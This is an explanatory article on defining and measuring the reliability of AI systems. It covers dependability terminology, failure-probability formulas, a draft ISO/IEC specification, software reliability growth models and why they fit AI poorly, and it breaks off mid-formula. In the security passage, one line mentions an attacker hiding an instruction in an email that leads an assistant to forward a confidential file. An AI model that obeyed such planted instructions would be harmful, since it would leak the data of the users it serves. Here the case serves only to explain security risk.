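# Measuring the Reliability of AI Systems: Definitions, Metrics and Unsolved Problems

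## What it means for an AI system to be reliable

The reliability of a system is the probability that it does what its users require over a stated amount of use and under stated conditions. Engineers developed the idea for machines and electronic equipment, extended it to software, and now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including image classifiers, self-driving cars, language models, and agents (language models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a calendar). For example, a hospital that buys a program to read scans wants to know how often it will misread scans of the hospital's own patients, taken on its own machines, over the coming year, and a score on test images from elsewhere only partly answers that question.

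Failures are harder to recognise in an AI system than in a machine like a pump, which stops pumping when it fails. When a language model invents a court case, the hardware keeps running, the program doesn't crash, and the reply arrives on time in good English. Somebody has to decide that the reply was a failure before anybody can count it.

The vocabulary of reliability is older than today's AI. In 1980 two engineering bodies, the IEEE and IFIP, formed a joint committee to settle the basic terms for computers that people have to rely on. Its work led to the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004).

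### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis and colleagues start from the service a system delivers, meaning its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

Suppose an assistant built on a language model books train tickets for European users, but its date-reading tool uses the American order and reads 04/03 as 3 April instead of 4 March. This defect is the fault. It lies dormant on a date such as 25/03, because there is no 25th month and the tool falls back on the correct reading. A request for 04/03 activates the fault, and "3 April" goes into the assistant's notes. The wrong date is an error but not yet a failure, because the assistant may still correct it, for example if the user also wrote "tomorrow" and the assistant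 notices the mismatch. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of a system, sometimes because of unplanned redundancy. If the assistant buys the ticket for 3 April, the error reaches the service the user receives, and the system has failed.

Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. To an engineer responsible only for the date tool, the tool failed when it returned the wrong date. To the engineer responsible for the whole assistant, the same event is an external fault that a better assistant would have tolerated.

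In a trained neural network, the fault is often the hardest link in the chain to identify. A programmer can point to the line of code that misreads a date, but nobody can point to such a line in a network that mistakes a tumour for a shadow, where the cause may lie in the training data, the learned weights or the prompt. The 2004 definition allows for this uncertainty because it describes a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

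Deciding whether a system has failed also takes judgement. Avižienis and colleagues assess failure against the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than its written specification. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail its users, in which case the fault is in the specification. The researchers concede that failures in this sense can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only later, by its consequences. These difficulties apply to much of AI, because hardly anyone has written down what counts as a correct reply to an arbitrary question. Testers use the term "oracle" for a procedure that decides whether an outcome was a failure, and a good one is hard to find for many AI systems.

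Any large system will fail sometimes, so people can depend on it only if its failures are rare and mild enough. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Their second definition gives a test, which is whether the system avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". In their account, dependability includes reliability (continuity of correct service), availability (readiness for correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment), integrity (absence of improper alterations to the system) and maintainability (the ability to undergo repair and modification). Security overlaps with dependability because it combines integrity and availability with confidentiality, and "dependability" is sometimes used more loosely to include security as well. A system can have any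 of these properties to a greater or lesser degree.

### Putting a number on reliability

"Continuity of correct service" doesn't specify how much service is required. *Reliability* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) online vocabulary, defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". The interval can be calendar time, operating cycles or distance, and engineers should always state the unit, according to a note in the entry. Another note explains that "reliability" can mean either the ability or the measure of it. As a measure, reliability is a probability, and *Reliability (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work on systems engineering, defines it that way.

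For most AI systems the natural unit is the demand: one occasion of use that can succeed or fail, such as an image, a request or a whole conversation. Write p for the failure probability per demand, the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its actual use. If every demand carries the same p, and a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely, then the chance of n successes in a row is

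R(n) = (1 − p)^n

A system that succeeds on 99% of its tasks (p = 0.01) has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. The chance of having had no failures falls below 50% at the 69th task. For a 99% chance of completing all 100 without a failure, p would have to be about one in 10,000, a hundredfold reduction in the failure rate.

A car or a monitoring system runs continuously, and there a failure rate is more convenient: λ failures per hour or per mile. If the rate stays constant, the chance of running for a time (or distance) t without failure is

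R(t) = e^(−λt)

A car that fails on average once in 10,000 miles has about a 90% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a failure, and a 37% chance of driving 10,000. For an AI assistant, multiplying the failure rate per request by the number of requests per hour gives the failure rate per hour. An assistant that fails on one request in 1,000 and receives 20 requests an hour therefore fails at a rate of 0.02 per hour, which gives it about an 85% chance of completing an eight-hour day without a failure. The same product can be accurately described as 99.9% reliable per request or 85% reliable per working day, and neither percentage means much without its unit.

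The power formula depends heavily on its assumption that failures are independent. Suppose that the 1% of failures all come from a single kind of task, on which the system fails every time. A user who sends 100 tasks drawn at random from the whole mix still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. A user who picks one task at random and sends it 100 times will see either no failures or 100, with a 99% chance of seeing none. The average p is the same for both users. The definition of reliability includes stated conditions because the probability depends on the inputs to a system as well as on the faults inside it, as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 notes (in a passage reproduced in a manual from Squoring, a maker of software-quality tools).

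### Accuracy, safety and other neighbours

Accuracy is the share of items in a fixed dataset that a system gets right. One minus accuracy is an estimate of p only if the dataset resembles the system's operational profile (the mix of demands and conditions it meets in use) and the scoring matches what users need. Accuracy also doesn't take n into account. A classifier that is 99% accurate on a firm's own images will get through about nine days in ten without a failure if the firm sends it ten images a day, but in practice it will never have a failure-free day if the firm sends it 10,000.

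Safety concerns the consequences of what a system does, so a system can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable. Suppose a program that sets insulin doses gets all but one in a million right, but the wrong dose is lethal and no alarm sounds. That is superb reliability by the usual standards of software, yet if 100,000 patients each receive ten doses a day, it means about one lethal dose a day. A driverless shuttle on a closed campus track, by contrast, might halt and call for an attendant whenever its cameras disagree, which happens several times a trip. It hurts nobody but hardly ever completes a journey unaided, so it is safe and unreliable. Avižienis and colleagues would call the shuttle fail-safe, because its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. They also note that some attributes conflict, including availability and safety, as they do in the shuttle,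 where each cautious halt interrupts service.

Security involves an adversary. An email assistant may sort ordinary mail for years without a mistake and still forward a confidential file when an attacker hides an instruction in a message. Failure counts from ordinary use do not predict this, because the attacker chooses the input instead of drawing it at random. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues thought it unfeasible to assign meaningful probabilities to security against deliberate attack, because there was no accepted theory for doing so.

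Availability is the fraction of time for which a system is ready to work. It does not measure how long the system runs between failures. A service that fails for one second in every hour is available 99.97% of the time, but it is useless for any job that needs a full day without interruption. A service that runs for four weeks without failing and then spends two days under repair suits that job much better, although it is available only 93% of the time.

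Robustness has two related senses. Avižienis and colleagues define it as dependability with respect to external faults. In writing on AI, it usually means how well performance holds up under changes in input or environment that leave the task the same, such as fog on a road or a typing error in a question. A system can be quite fragile in this second sense and still be reliable if such changes are rare where people use it.

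Standards define these terms differently. The 2004 taxonomy treats availability and reliability as separate properties at the same level. ISO 25010, which sets out a quality model for software products, makes availability part of reliability, and its counterpart for AI, ISO/IEC 25059, also includes robustness in reliability. So a vendor's "reliability score" may or may not include uptime.

### Consistent behaviour or freedom from failure?

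There is a more basic disagreement about what "reliability" means. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), a common vocabulary for AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". This definition specifies no time interval or conditions and doesn't mention failure. The same wording appears earlier in Electropedia's entry *reliability, Internet of Things* (2020), which credits it to a 2018 vocabulary of information security.

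Some AI organizations use the engineering definition. NIST, the US standards institute, defines reliability in its AI Risk Management Framework as performing as required, without failure, for a given time interval, wording it took from another ISO/IEC document. (NIST is now revising the framework, according to its *Measure* page, so the wording may change.) Some sources use both definitions. The handbook entry *Reliability*, from the European research network TAILOR, describes reliability as a measure of consistency of operation, then gives the usual definition as the probability that a system performs its intended functions.

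An ISO/IEC committee is writing a standard on measuring the reliability of AI. In August 2024 its working group on trustworthiness circulated a plan, ISO/IEC's *Outline for Form 4* (2024), which contains both readings of reliability. It adopts the "consistent intended behaviour" definition for reliability, then defines a "reliability level" as a measure of failure-free operation for a specified period under stated conditions. It also includes a disclaimer that reliability assessment "does not determine whether an AI output is factually correct", nor whether it is fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust. The formal proposal that followed in October, ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), repeats the disclaimer.

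The outline's first sample case seems inconsistent with it. In the example, an agent reads users' email and calendars and proposes client meetings, but it sometimes misidentifies the participants or calendar entries and so proposes meetings that overlap or are otherwise incorrect. ISO/IEC class this as a reliability failure. But an incorrect meeting proposal is a wrong output, and if that counts as a reliability failure, it is hard to see why a wrong fact from a chatbot wouldn't.

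The disclaimer can be defended on two readings. On the narrow reading, only breakdowns (crashes, timeouts, malformed output) count as failures. In the second sample case, a supplier updates its language model, the output no longer has the format that a customer's system needs, and that system stops working. This case fits the narrow reading, but the wrong meetings do not. On the broader reading, the disclaimer means only that somebody else decides which outputs were failures, and reliability assessment uses the resulting log to estimate how often failures will occur in future. This is probably the better interpretation because it accommodates both sample cases, though the outline does not state it. It also means that the reliability figure can be no more accurate than the decisions in the log.

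Whether an AI system counts as reliable can depend on whether the definition requires correct answers. For example, an airline's chatbot might tell every customer who asks that they have 60 days to get a refund, when the limit is 30. The chatbot always gives the same answer, never crashes and responds within a second.

This chatbot is perfect if one measures only consistency. It doesn't quite meet the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, which also includes the word "intended", because the airline presumably did not intend to misinform people. The requirement is plainer in a later clause of the same vocabulary, as ISO/IEC report it in the proposal, where a reliable system provides the required predictions, recommendations and decisions "consistently correctly". In practice, the problem arises when a tester runs the same question 20 times, finds 20 identical answers and reports high reliability.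 Agreement between runs is easy to compute without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour was intended.

If reliability means freedom from failure, whether the chatbot is reliable depends on what the airline requires of it. If the airline requires correct information, every one of those answers is a failure. If the airline specified only "reply within three seconds", the chatbot has met its specification, and the fault lies in the specification. In their 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues call a failure consistent when all users perceive the incorrect service identically, so for them consistency can describe failures as well as successes.

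Suppose that the refund question makes up 2% of conversations and that the chatbot handles everything else correctly. Then p is 0.02, and the chance of 100 randomly drawn conversations without a failure is about 13%. A second chatbot is identical except that it gives the right refund limit half of the time, at random. It is less consistent but more reliable by the failure-free measure, because its p is 0.01 and its chance of 100 conversations without a failure is about 37%.

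The first chatbot still has the advantage that its fault is what Avižienis and colleagues call solid. Anybody can reproduce it, so the airline can find it after a single complaint and fix it quickly. The second chatbot's fault is elusive, and a tester who asks once has an even chance of missing it. Consistency is therefore worth measuring, but separately from reliability in the failure-free sense, because only the latter shows how likely customers are to get a wrong answer.

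### The planned ISO/IEC specification

The committee's document, ISO/IEC TS 25570, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, will be a technical specification. It will cover methods and mechanisms for assessing the reliability of an AI system, with metrics and a procedure "from a statistical perspective". National bodies had until 27 January 2025 to vote on the proposal, and DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the project to 12 February 2025. The document entered the working-draft stage on 27 May 2026 and still has to go through committee review. The latest target date in the proposal is 15 May 2027, and the definitions may well change before then.

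The 2024 outline includes a banking example that shows why such a document needs careful arithmetic, because its reliability figure doesn't fit the rest of the account. The reliability of a bank's rule engine was measured only after the engine had passed extensive testing, and ISO/IEC gives the probability of one hour of failure-free operation as 10^-8. Taken literally, and at a constant failure rate, this means a failure about every three minutes, which is odd for a product that had just passed its tests. If the figure is instead the probability of a failure within the hour, the engine already far exceeded the target its developers then set, an 85% chance of 24 hours without failure, which allows about one failure in six days. The developers went on to find and fix 45 more potential failures, but under either reading this is hard to interpret as evidence for the method.

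The statistical models come from conventional engineering. ISO/IEC list nonhomogeneous Poisson processes, which treat failures as random events whose rate changes over time, along with spline, Gompertz and Weibull models and two models named after the software engineer John Musa. Most of them serve as reliability growth models, which predict future failures from those seen while engineers repair faults. The outline's one worked AI example applies such models to self-driving cars and counts a failure each time the test driver had to take over. No single model fitted all four companies. The Gompertz model suited Waymo and Cruise, the Weibull model suited Pony AI, and the Musa-Okumoto model suited Zoox. The outline's chapters on machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning have only headings so far.

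## How the reliability of ordinary software is measured

The statistical models on ISO/IEC's list come from a theory that engineers began building in the early 1970s for programs that people wrote line by line. The theory works well for modest reliability claims, such as one failure in 1,000 demands. But by 1993, researchers had found that no practical amount of testing can show that a complex program is as reliable as an airliner's flight controls need to be. This limit applies to complex software whether or not it uses AI.

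### Why a program that never wears out can fail at random

A program's faults are there from the day it ships, because it has no parts to wear down as a pump's bearings do. If a payroll program miscalculates holiday pay for anybody who joined the firm on 29 February, it will make the same mistake for every such employee until somebody repairs it. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, conceded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software reliability is meaningless in this narrow sense, because a program either matches its specification or doesn't.

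The randomness comes from the inputs. Nobody in the payroll office knows when the firm will next hire someone on 29 February, so the date of the next failure is uncertain even though the fault is always present. The formula for the probability of n successes in a row, (1 − p)^n, therefore applies to a program as well as to a part that breaks at random.

Probabilities apply to software failures because the arrival of an input that triggers a fault is a matter of chance, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Safety engineers often call hardware failures "random" and software failures "systematic", which can make people think that probabilities apply only to hardware. Littlewood calls the distinction very misleading, because "systematic" describes only how a fault produces a failure once the right input arrives. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific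 property of large language models*, gives ignorance as another reason to use probabilities, because even a tester who knew every future input would not know which of them trigger faults.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability are different jobs

Testers looking for faults choose inputs likely to expose them, such as empty files, leap days and negative prices. To estimate p, they have to draw inputs in the proportions in which users will send them, and most of those inputs are routine. Zhao compares the two jobs to driving practice and a driving exam. An instructor keeps going back to whatever the learner does badly, so the number of mistakes in a lesson is a poor guide to the number on an ordinary trip.

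Counting the faults in a program doesn't measure its reliability. The classic evidence is a 1984 study by Ed Adams of IBM of the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. He sorted the faults by how often each would cause a failure. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) averaged his figures over the nine products and calculated the share of failures each class of fault causes.

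| Years of use per failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Presumably these were found only because so many customers were running the products. The 1.4% of faults in the two most troublesome classes cause more than half of the failures.

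Zhao illustrates this with an example. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers the rate by 0.2 failures a year, which is ten times as much.

Cobb and Mills used the table to argue against coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through the code and so are as likely to hit a rare fault as a common one. They preferred usage testing, which draws inputs at random from expected use, and calculated that the next fix it leads to improves reliability 21 times as much. (The ratio of the average gains in their own table is about 30.) But they treated all failures as equally bad. If the 5,000-year fault is in a reactor's shutdown system, an engineer may well want to look for it.

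### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a program passes n tests without a failure, on inputs drawn from its operational profile. Its p could still be above zero, because a program with a small p will often get through n tests by luck. The chance of such luck is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of being fooled in this way, so they set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

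To claim with 95% confidence that a program fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the tester sets p = 0.001. Then n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. For small p, n ≈ 3/p at this confidence level.

Higher confidence requires more tests. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence in the same claim, one failure in 1,000 demands, requires about 4,600 tests. A claim ten times as strong, one failure in 10,000 demands, requires about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

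The 95% means that a program with a p of 0.001 or worse would pass all 2,995 tests at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that p is below 0.001. A program with a p of 0.0001, ten times better than the claim requires, still has a 26% chance of failing at least one of those tests. A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 4,740 tests for the same claim. If a programmer repairs the fault instead, Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count from zero.

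The bound holds only under several assumptions, which Zhao sets out for tests of this kind:

- The test inputs follow the operational profile. If a kind of demand that makes up 1% of real use never appears in the tests, the program could fail on every one of those demands, and p could be 0.01 however many tests it passes.
- The tests are independent of one another. If testers run ten near-copies of each input, and the ten always pass or fail together, then 2,995 tests are worth about 300 and support a claim of only one failure in 100.
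- The program and its settings stay the same throughout, and each test starts from the same conditions. An update halfway through leaves the tester with two shorter tests of two different programs.
- The oracle recognises every failure. If it misses half of them, 2,995 apparently clean tests support a claim of only one failure in 500.

### How a reliability growth model works

Most programs fail during testing, and starting again from zero after each repair throws away a lot of data. A reliability growth model uses that data. Testers run the program until it fails and record how long it lasted. A programmer fixes the fault, and the testers run the program again. As programmers remove faults, the gaps between failures tend to get longer. The model is a formula for how the gaps lengthen. An analyst fits it to the gaps recorded so far, then uses it to estimate the current failure rate and predict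 later ones.

The log-linear model of software reliability came out of experiments that Boeing ran for NASA. *Software reliability* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982) reports the first, in which two programmers each wrote programs for three problems. *Software Reliability* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) reports the follow-up and describes the procedure. A computer fed each program random inputs and compared the outputs with those of an older program that had done the same job for some time. When the two disagreed, the researchers recorded the failure, corrected the error and carried on. They then went back to the original faulty program and repeated the process with fresh inputs, 50 times for each program in the follow-up. Ordinary debugging happens only once, so it gives a single failure history and a much poorer estimate of the failure rate at each stage.

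Nagel and Skrivan found that the errors differed so widely in their failure rates that many of the popular models of the day could not be right. They also found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as the number of corrected errors rose. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking programs, found roughly the same pattern. Written as a formula, with p_k for the failure probability per input at stage k, the model is

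ln(p_k) = a + bk

Butler and Finelli fitted this line to the data from A1, one of the six original programs. The fit gave a = 0.2358 and b = −1.415, so each correction divides the failure probability by about four. The last column below follows from those two numbers.

| Stage | Measured failure probability per input | Fitted line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9803 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.1068 | 0.075 |
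| 3 | 0.002602 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.002104 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.001176 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.0007659 | 0.00026 |

At stage 7 the line predicts a failure probability of 0.0000634, or about one failure in 16,000 inputs. The method is attractive because this prediction needs no further testing.

The line is a fairly rough fit. By stage 6 it is too optimistic by a factor of three, and the last three corrections each improved the program by a factor of only about 1.5. Adams's table suggests that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them does less good. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a similar example from a command and control system, using a different kind of measurement. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, a growth model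 put the average time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, nearly 12 times as much running time, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, less than four times the earlier figure.

No single growth model is accurate everywhere, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to pick the right one in advance. ISO/IEC had the same problem with its four self-driving car companies. Littlewood and Strigini recommended running several models on the same failure data and checking which had predicted well so far. If this was done and the test inputs resembled real use, they thought accurate predictions were possible for many programs, as long as the reliability goal was modest.

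Littlewood's most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software is that they extend a trend, and so assume that the latest fix was about as good as the earlier ones. But a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and the earlier failures contain no information about the latest fix. This is a realistic worry, since Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most of the failures he studied to attempts to fix earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that some large systems reach a point at which another fix is as likely to do harm as good.

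### Butler and Finelli's 114,000 years

In aviation, the most frequently quoted requirement, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Even at that rate, a system used in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

Butler and Finelli worked with a similar figure, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. At a constant failure rate, the average time to a failure is then

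10 / −ln(1 − 10^-9) ≈ 10^10 hours

This is about 1.14 million years. A laboratory can run several copies at once, but Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten, which would reduce the wait to 114,155 years. Even 10,000 copies would need 114 years. These figures are the expected wait for a single failure, which is too little evidence for a confident estimate. By the zero-failure bound, 95% confidence would require testing for about three times as long without a failure.

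Butler and Finelli used A1 to test whether extrapolating with a growth model could avoid impractically long testing. They assumed, in the model's favor, that the straight line continues all the way down. A flight control system might process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission means 2.78 × 10^-15 for each input. The fitted line falls below that level at stage 24, so the team has to find and remove 23 bugs. Just before its removal, the 23rd bug causes a failure about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding that bug takes 340,000 years on average.

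For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Faster improvement shortens the wait, but even in the program that improved fastest, where each correction cut the failure probability by a factor of about 37, it was 45,000 years. Until the last bug is removed, the program falls short of the requirement by no more than the factor that one correction gains. Finding that bug therefore takes less time than the 1.14 million years of testing one copy directly, but still about 4% to 60% as long across the six programs. Using a growth model avoids the testing after the final repair but still requires the testing needed to reach it.

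The straight-line assumption was also optimistic. If A1 had kept improving by a factor of 1.5 per correction, as it did over its last three corrections, it would have needed about 65 more after stage 6 instead of 18.

Testing takes less time for a system that acts rarely, as long as testers can run its inputs quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected testing time of 16 days. At one input a minute, with tests a thousand times faster than real use and a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, the last bug in the six programs would still take between 19 and 66 years to find. They add that checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it. Writing several versions of the program and having them vote is not enough to support the reliability claim either, because someone would have to show that the versions almost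 never fail together.

### What Littlewood and Strigini thought could be claimed

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by another route. They asked what somebody who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Their answer is Bayesian, meaning that it treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. The chance that the program runs for a further t hours without failing comes out as

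t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires first observing the program run for a billion hours without failing.

A person who starts with a favourable opinion of a program can claim more reliability for it, but most of the confidence then comes from that opinion. In one example, an engineer can test a program for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must more or less believe it before testing begins.

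Littlewood and Strigini then looked at where such a belief could come from. One possible source is the development method's track record. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and we start with no opinion about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that is 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance that the new system misses its target. Another possible source is mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

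Some complex systems are extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argue that people learn this from years of operation and can't establish it beforehand. They saw two honest responses. One is to accept that the number can't be confirmed and decide on other grounds whether the system is good enough. The other is to design the surroundings so that nobody needs such reliable software, as the British nuclear industry did. Its guidelines did not let anyone assume a failure probability per demand better than 10^-4 for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence for the software at Sizewell B supported only 10^-3, not the 10^-4 first required, and a second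 look at the plant's safety case found that 10^-3 was enough.

Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178, prescribed good practice but set no numerical target for software errors, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results at the level of reliability required. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by a method that can't show the requirement has been met. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, does recommend probabilistic testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

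Some twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic message was still valid and that requirements were stricter than ever. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure they gave for Sizewell B's protection system as a whole. They were also disappointed by how little anyone had learned from two decades of practice. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

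Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 on the failure probability anyone can claim for software, though people often cite it for one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect, and it changes with technology. They write that it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a reactor protection program of a few lines and to a national air traffic control network. If they rewrote the paper, their main change would be to put more emphasis on how confident one can be in a claim, alongside the failure probability claimed.

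Littlewood and Strigini also disagreed with two groups of colleagues. Some engineers they respected thought that putting probabilities on design faults at all was dangerous self-delusion. Others had used the 1993 argument to defend DO-178, arguing that nobody can demonstrate 10^-9 anyway. Littlewood and Strigini replied that both groups still have to show that their preferred methods make accidents rare enough, and that this is itself a question about probabilities. That seems right, since a regulator who approves an aircraft without estimating its accident rate is still assuming that the rate is low enough.

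By 2011 computing had become much cheaper, and testers could simulate far more demands than in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this but thought that it shifted the main worry from having too few tests to reveal a rare failure to whether the test equipment reproduces real use and whether the oracle judges the results correctly. Running more tests on the same equipment with the same oracle doesn't resolve either question.

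## Which assumptions of software reliability theory fail for AI

Engineers use software reliability theory to estimate how often a program will fail in use, based on its test record and what they know about the program. The theory depends on seven premises, some of which were so natural for hand-written programs that engineers seldom had to state them. Zhao's comparison of image classifiers, self-driving vehicles and language model services (the model plus its prompt, document search, filters and so on) is relevant to all the premises below except those about repair and design knowledge.

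1. There is a specification to judge each output against. For a classifier, reference labels do this job, although some labels are wrong. Anybody can count a vehicle's collisions, but judging a near miss may take an expert and a reconstruction of events. A language model service often has no specification for part of its work, such as getting the tone of an email right.
2. Engineers can locate a fault, and repairing it removes it. This fails for the learned parts of all three systems. It still holds for the ordinary code around them, such as a vehicle's emergency-braking rule or the program that fetches documents for a language model.
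3. The program stays fixed. A hospital can freeze a classifier, along with the software that prepares its images. Vehicle makers keep updating their software and maps, and the provider of a language model service can change the model, prompt or filters at any time.
4. Testers know the operational profile. A hospital can estimate it for a classifier from past scans. For a vehicle, a list of permitted roads and weather isn't enough, because testers also need to know how often each combination occurs. For a language model service, the profile covers the users' purposes, languages and earlier messages, and it keeps changing.
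5. Executions are independent. Scans of different patients roughly are, but ten scans of one patient are not. Neighbouring miles share a road, the weather and the traffic. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input to the next one.
6. Equivalent inputs get equivalent treatment. A programmer can make a calculator ignore spaces, so that testing "17+25" also tests "17 + 25". A classifier may change its answer when a few pixels change invisibly, a vehicle when another car takes a slightly different path, and a language model when a user rewords the question.
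7. Knowledge of the design supplements the tests. Engineers have this knowledge for the conventional code in all three systems, but not for the learned parts.

Most of these problems already existed for ordinary software. According to Zhao, statisticians have methods for handling uncertain operational profiles, correlated tests and evidence carried over from an earlier version, but language models make all of these methods harder to apply.

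The zero-failure bound doesn't depend on premises 2 and 7. If a hospital freezes a classifier and it correctly diagnoses every scan in a random sample from the hospital's own workload, the hospital can use the bound just as it could for a hand-written program, because the program's internals don't affect the bound. Repair and design knowledge matter when someone wants to claim more than the tests alone support, either by extrapolating from a series of repairs or by arguing that the program had few faults to begin with.

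### Retraining as repair

A programmer can fix a tool that misreads 04/03 as April 3 by changing a few lines, and requests without dates will run through the same code as before. Retraining a neural network adjusts weights that the network also uses for other inputs, so correcting its answers to one kind of input can change its answers to others. *RiskBlend* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the most useful tests after an update, defines a "regression fault" as an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

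Overall accuracy can rise even when retraining introduces regression faults. If retraining raises a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 96%, it may have fixed 1% of cases and broken none, or fixed 4% and broken 3%. If a user's inputs all fall within that 3%, the retrained system fails on every input it used to handle correctly.

Changing a prompt can have the same effect without retraining. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives the wrong refund deadline, and a developer adds "Customers have 30 days" to its prompt. This corrects the refund answers, but the new sentence is also part of the input to every other conversation, so the chatbot may start giving 30 days as the deadline for reporting lost luggage.

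Growth models make little allowance for bad fixes. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a study of outages in machine-learning services, notes that such models typically assume a finite number of defects and describe only how reliability grows. One of the oldest, the Jelinski-Moranda model, also assumes that every fix removes the defect and introduces no new ones. Bad fixes are common in ordinary software too, as Adams's IBM data showed, but there a programmer can at least see which code changed.

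A forecast can be far too optimistic when retraining introduces new failures. Suppose a system fails on 8% of demands, and each retraining fixes half of the remaining failures but introduces failures on another 0.5% of demands. The failure probability falls to 4.5%, then 2.75%, then about 1.9%. An analyst who fits the log-linear model to those four figures will predict a failure probability of about 0.06% after ten retrainings. The actual probability will be about 1%, roughly 17 times higher, and it will stay there with further retraining because each round will introduce as many failures as it fixes.

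In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) also doubt that the reliability of an AI system approaches 100% as testing continues, because some errors may be impossible to remove. They point to a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that combines two independent streams of failures, one whose rate falls over time and one whose rate is constant. This model is more realistic, but the constant rate is hard to estimate from early data because the other stream still produces most of the failures.

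### The SMART framework and its counting process

Hong and colleagues propose a broader framework called SMART, named for its five steps: describe the system's structure, choose metrics, analyse why the system fails, assess its reliability and plan the tests. Much of it is a checklist of what to decide before collecting data. The mathematics is in the assessment step, where they model failures as a counting process, a running count of events that occur at random times.

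The model separates the events that disturb a system from the failures that follow. There are k kinds of disturbance, such as noisy data, an unfamiliar object or a deliberate attack. Disturbances of kind j arrive at a rate λ_j(t), which depends on the surroundings, and each one causes a failure with probability p_j, which depends on properties of the system such as how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. The overall failure rate is

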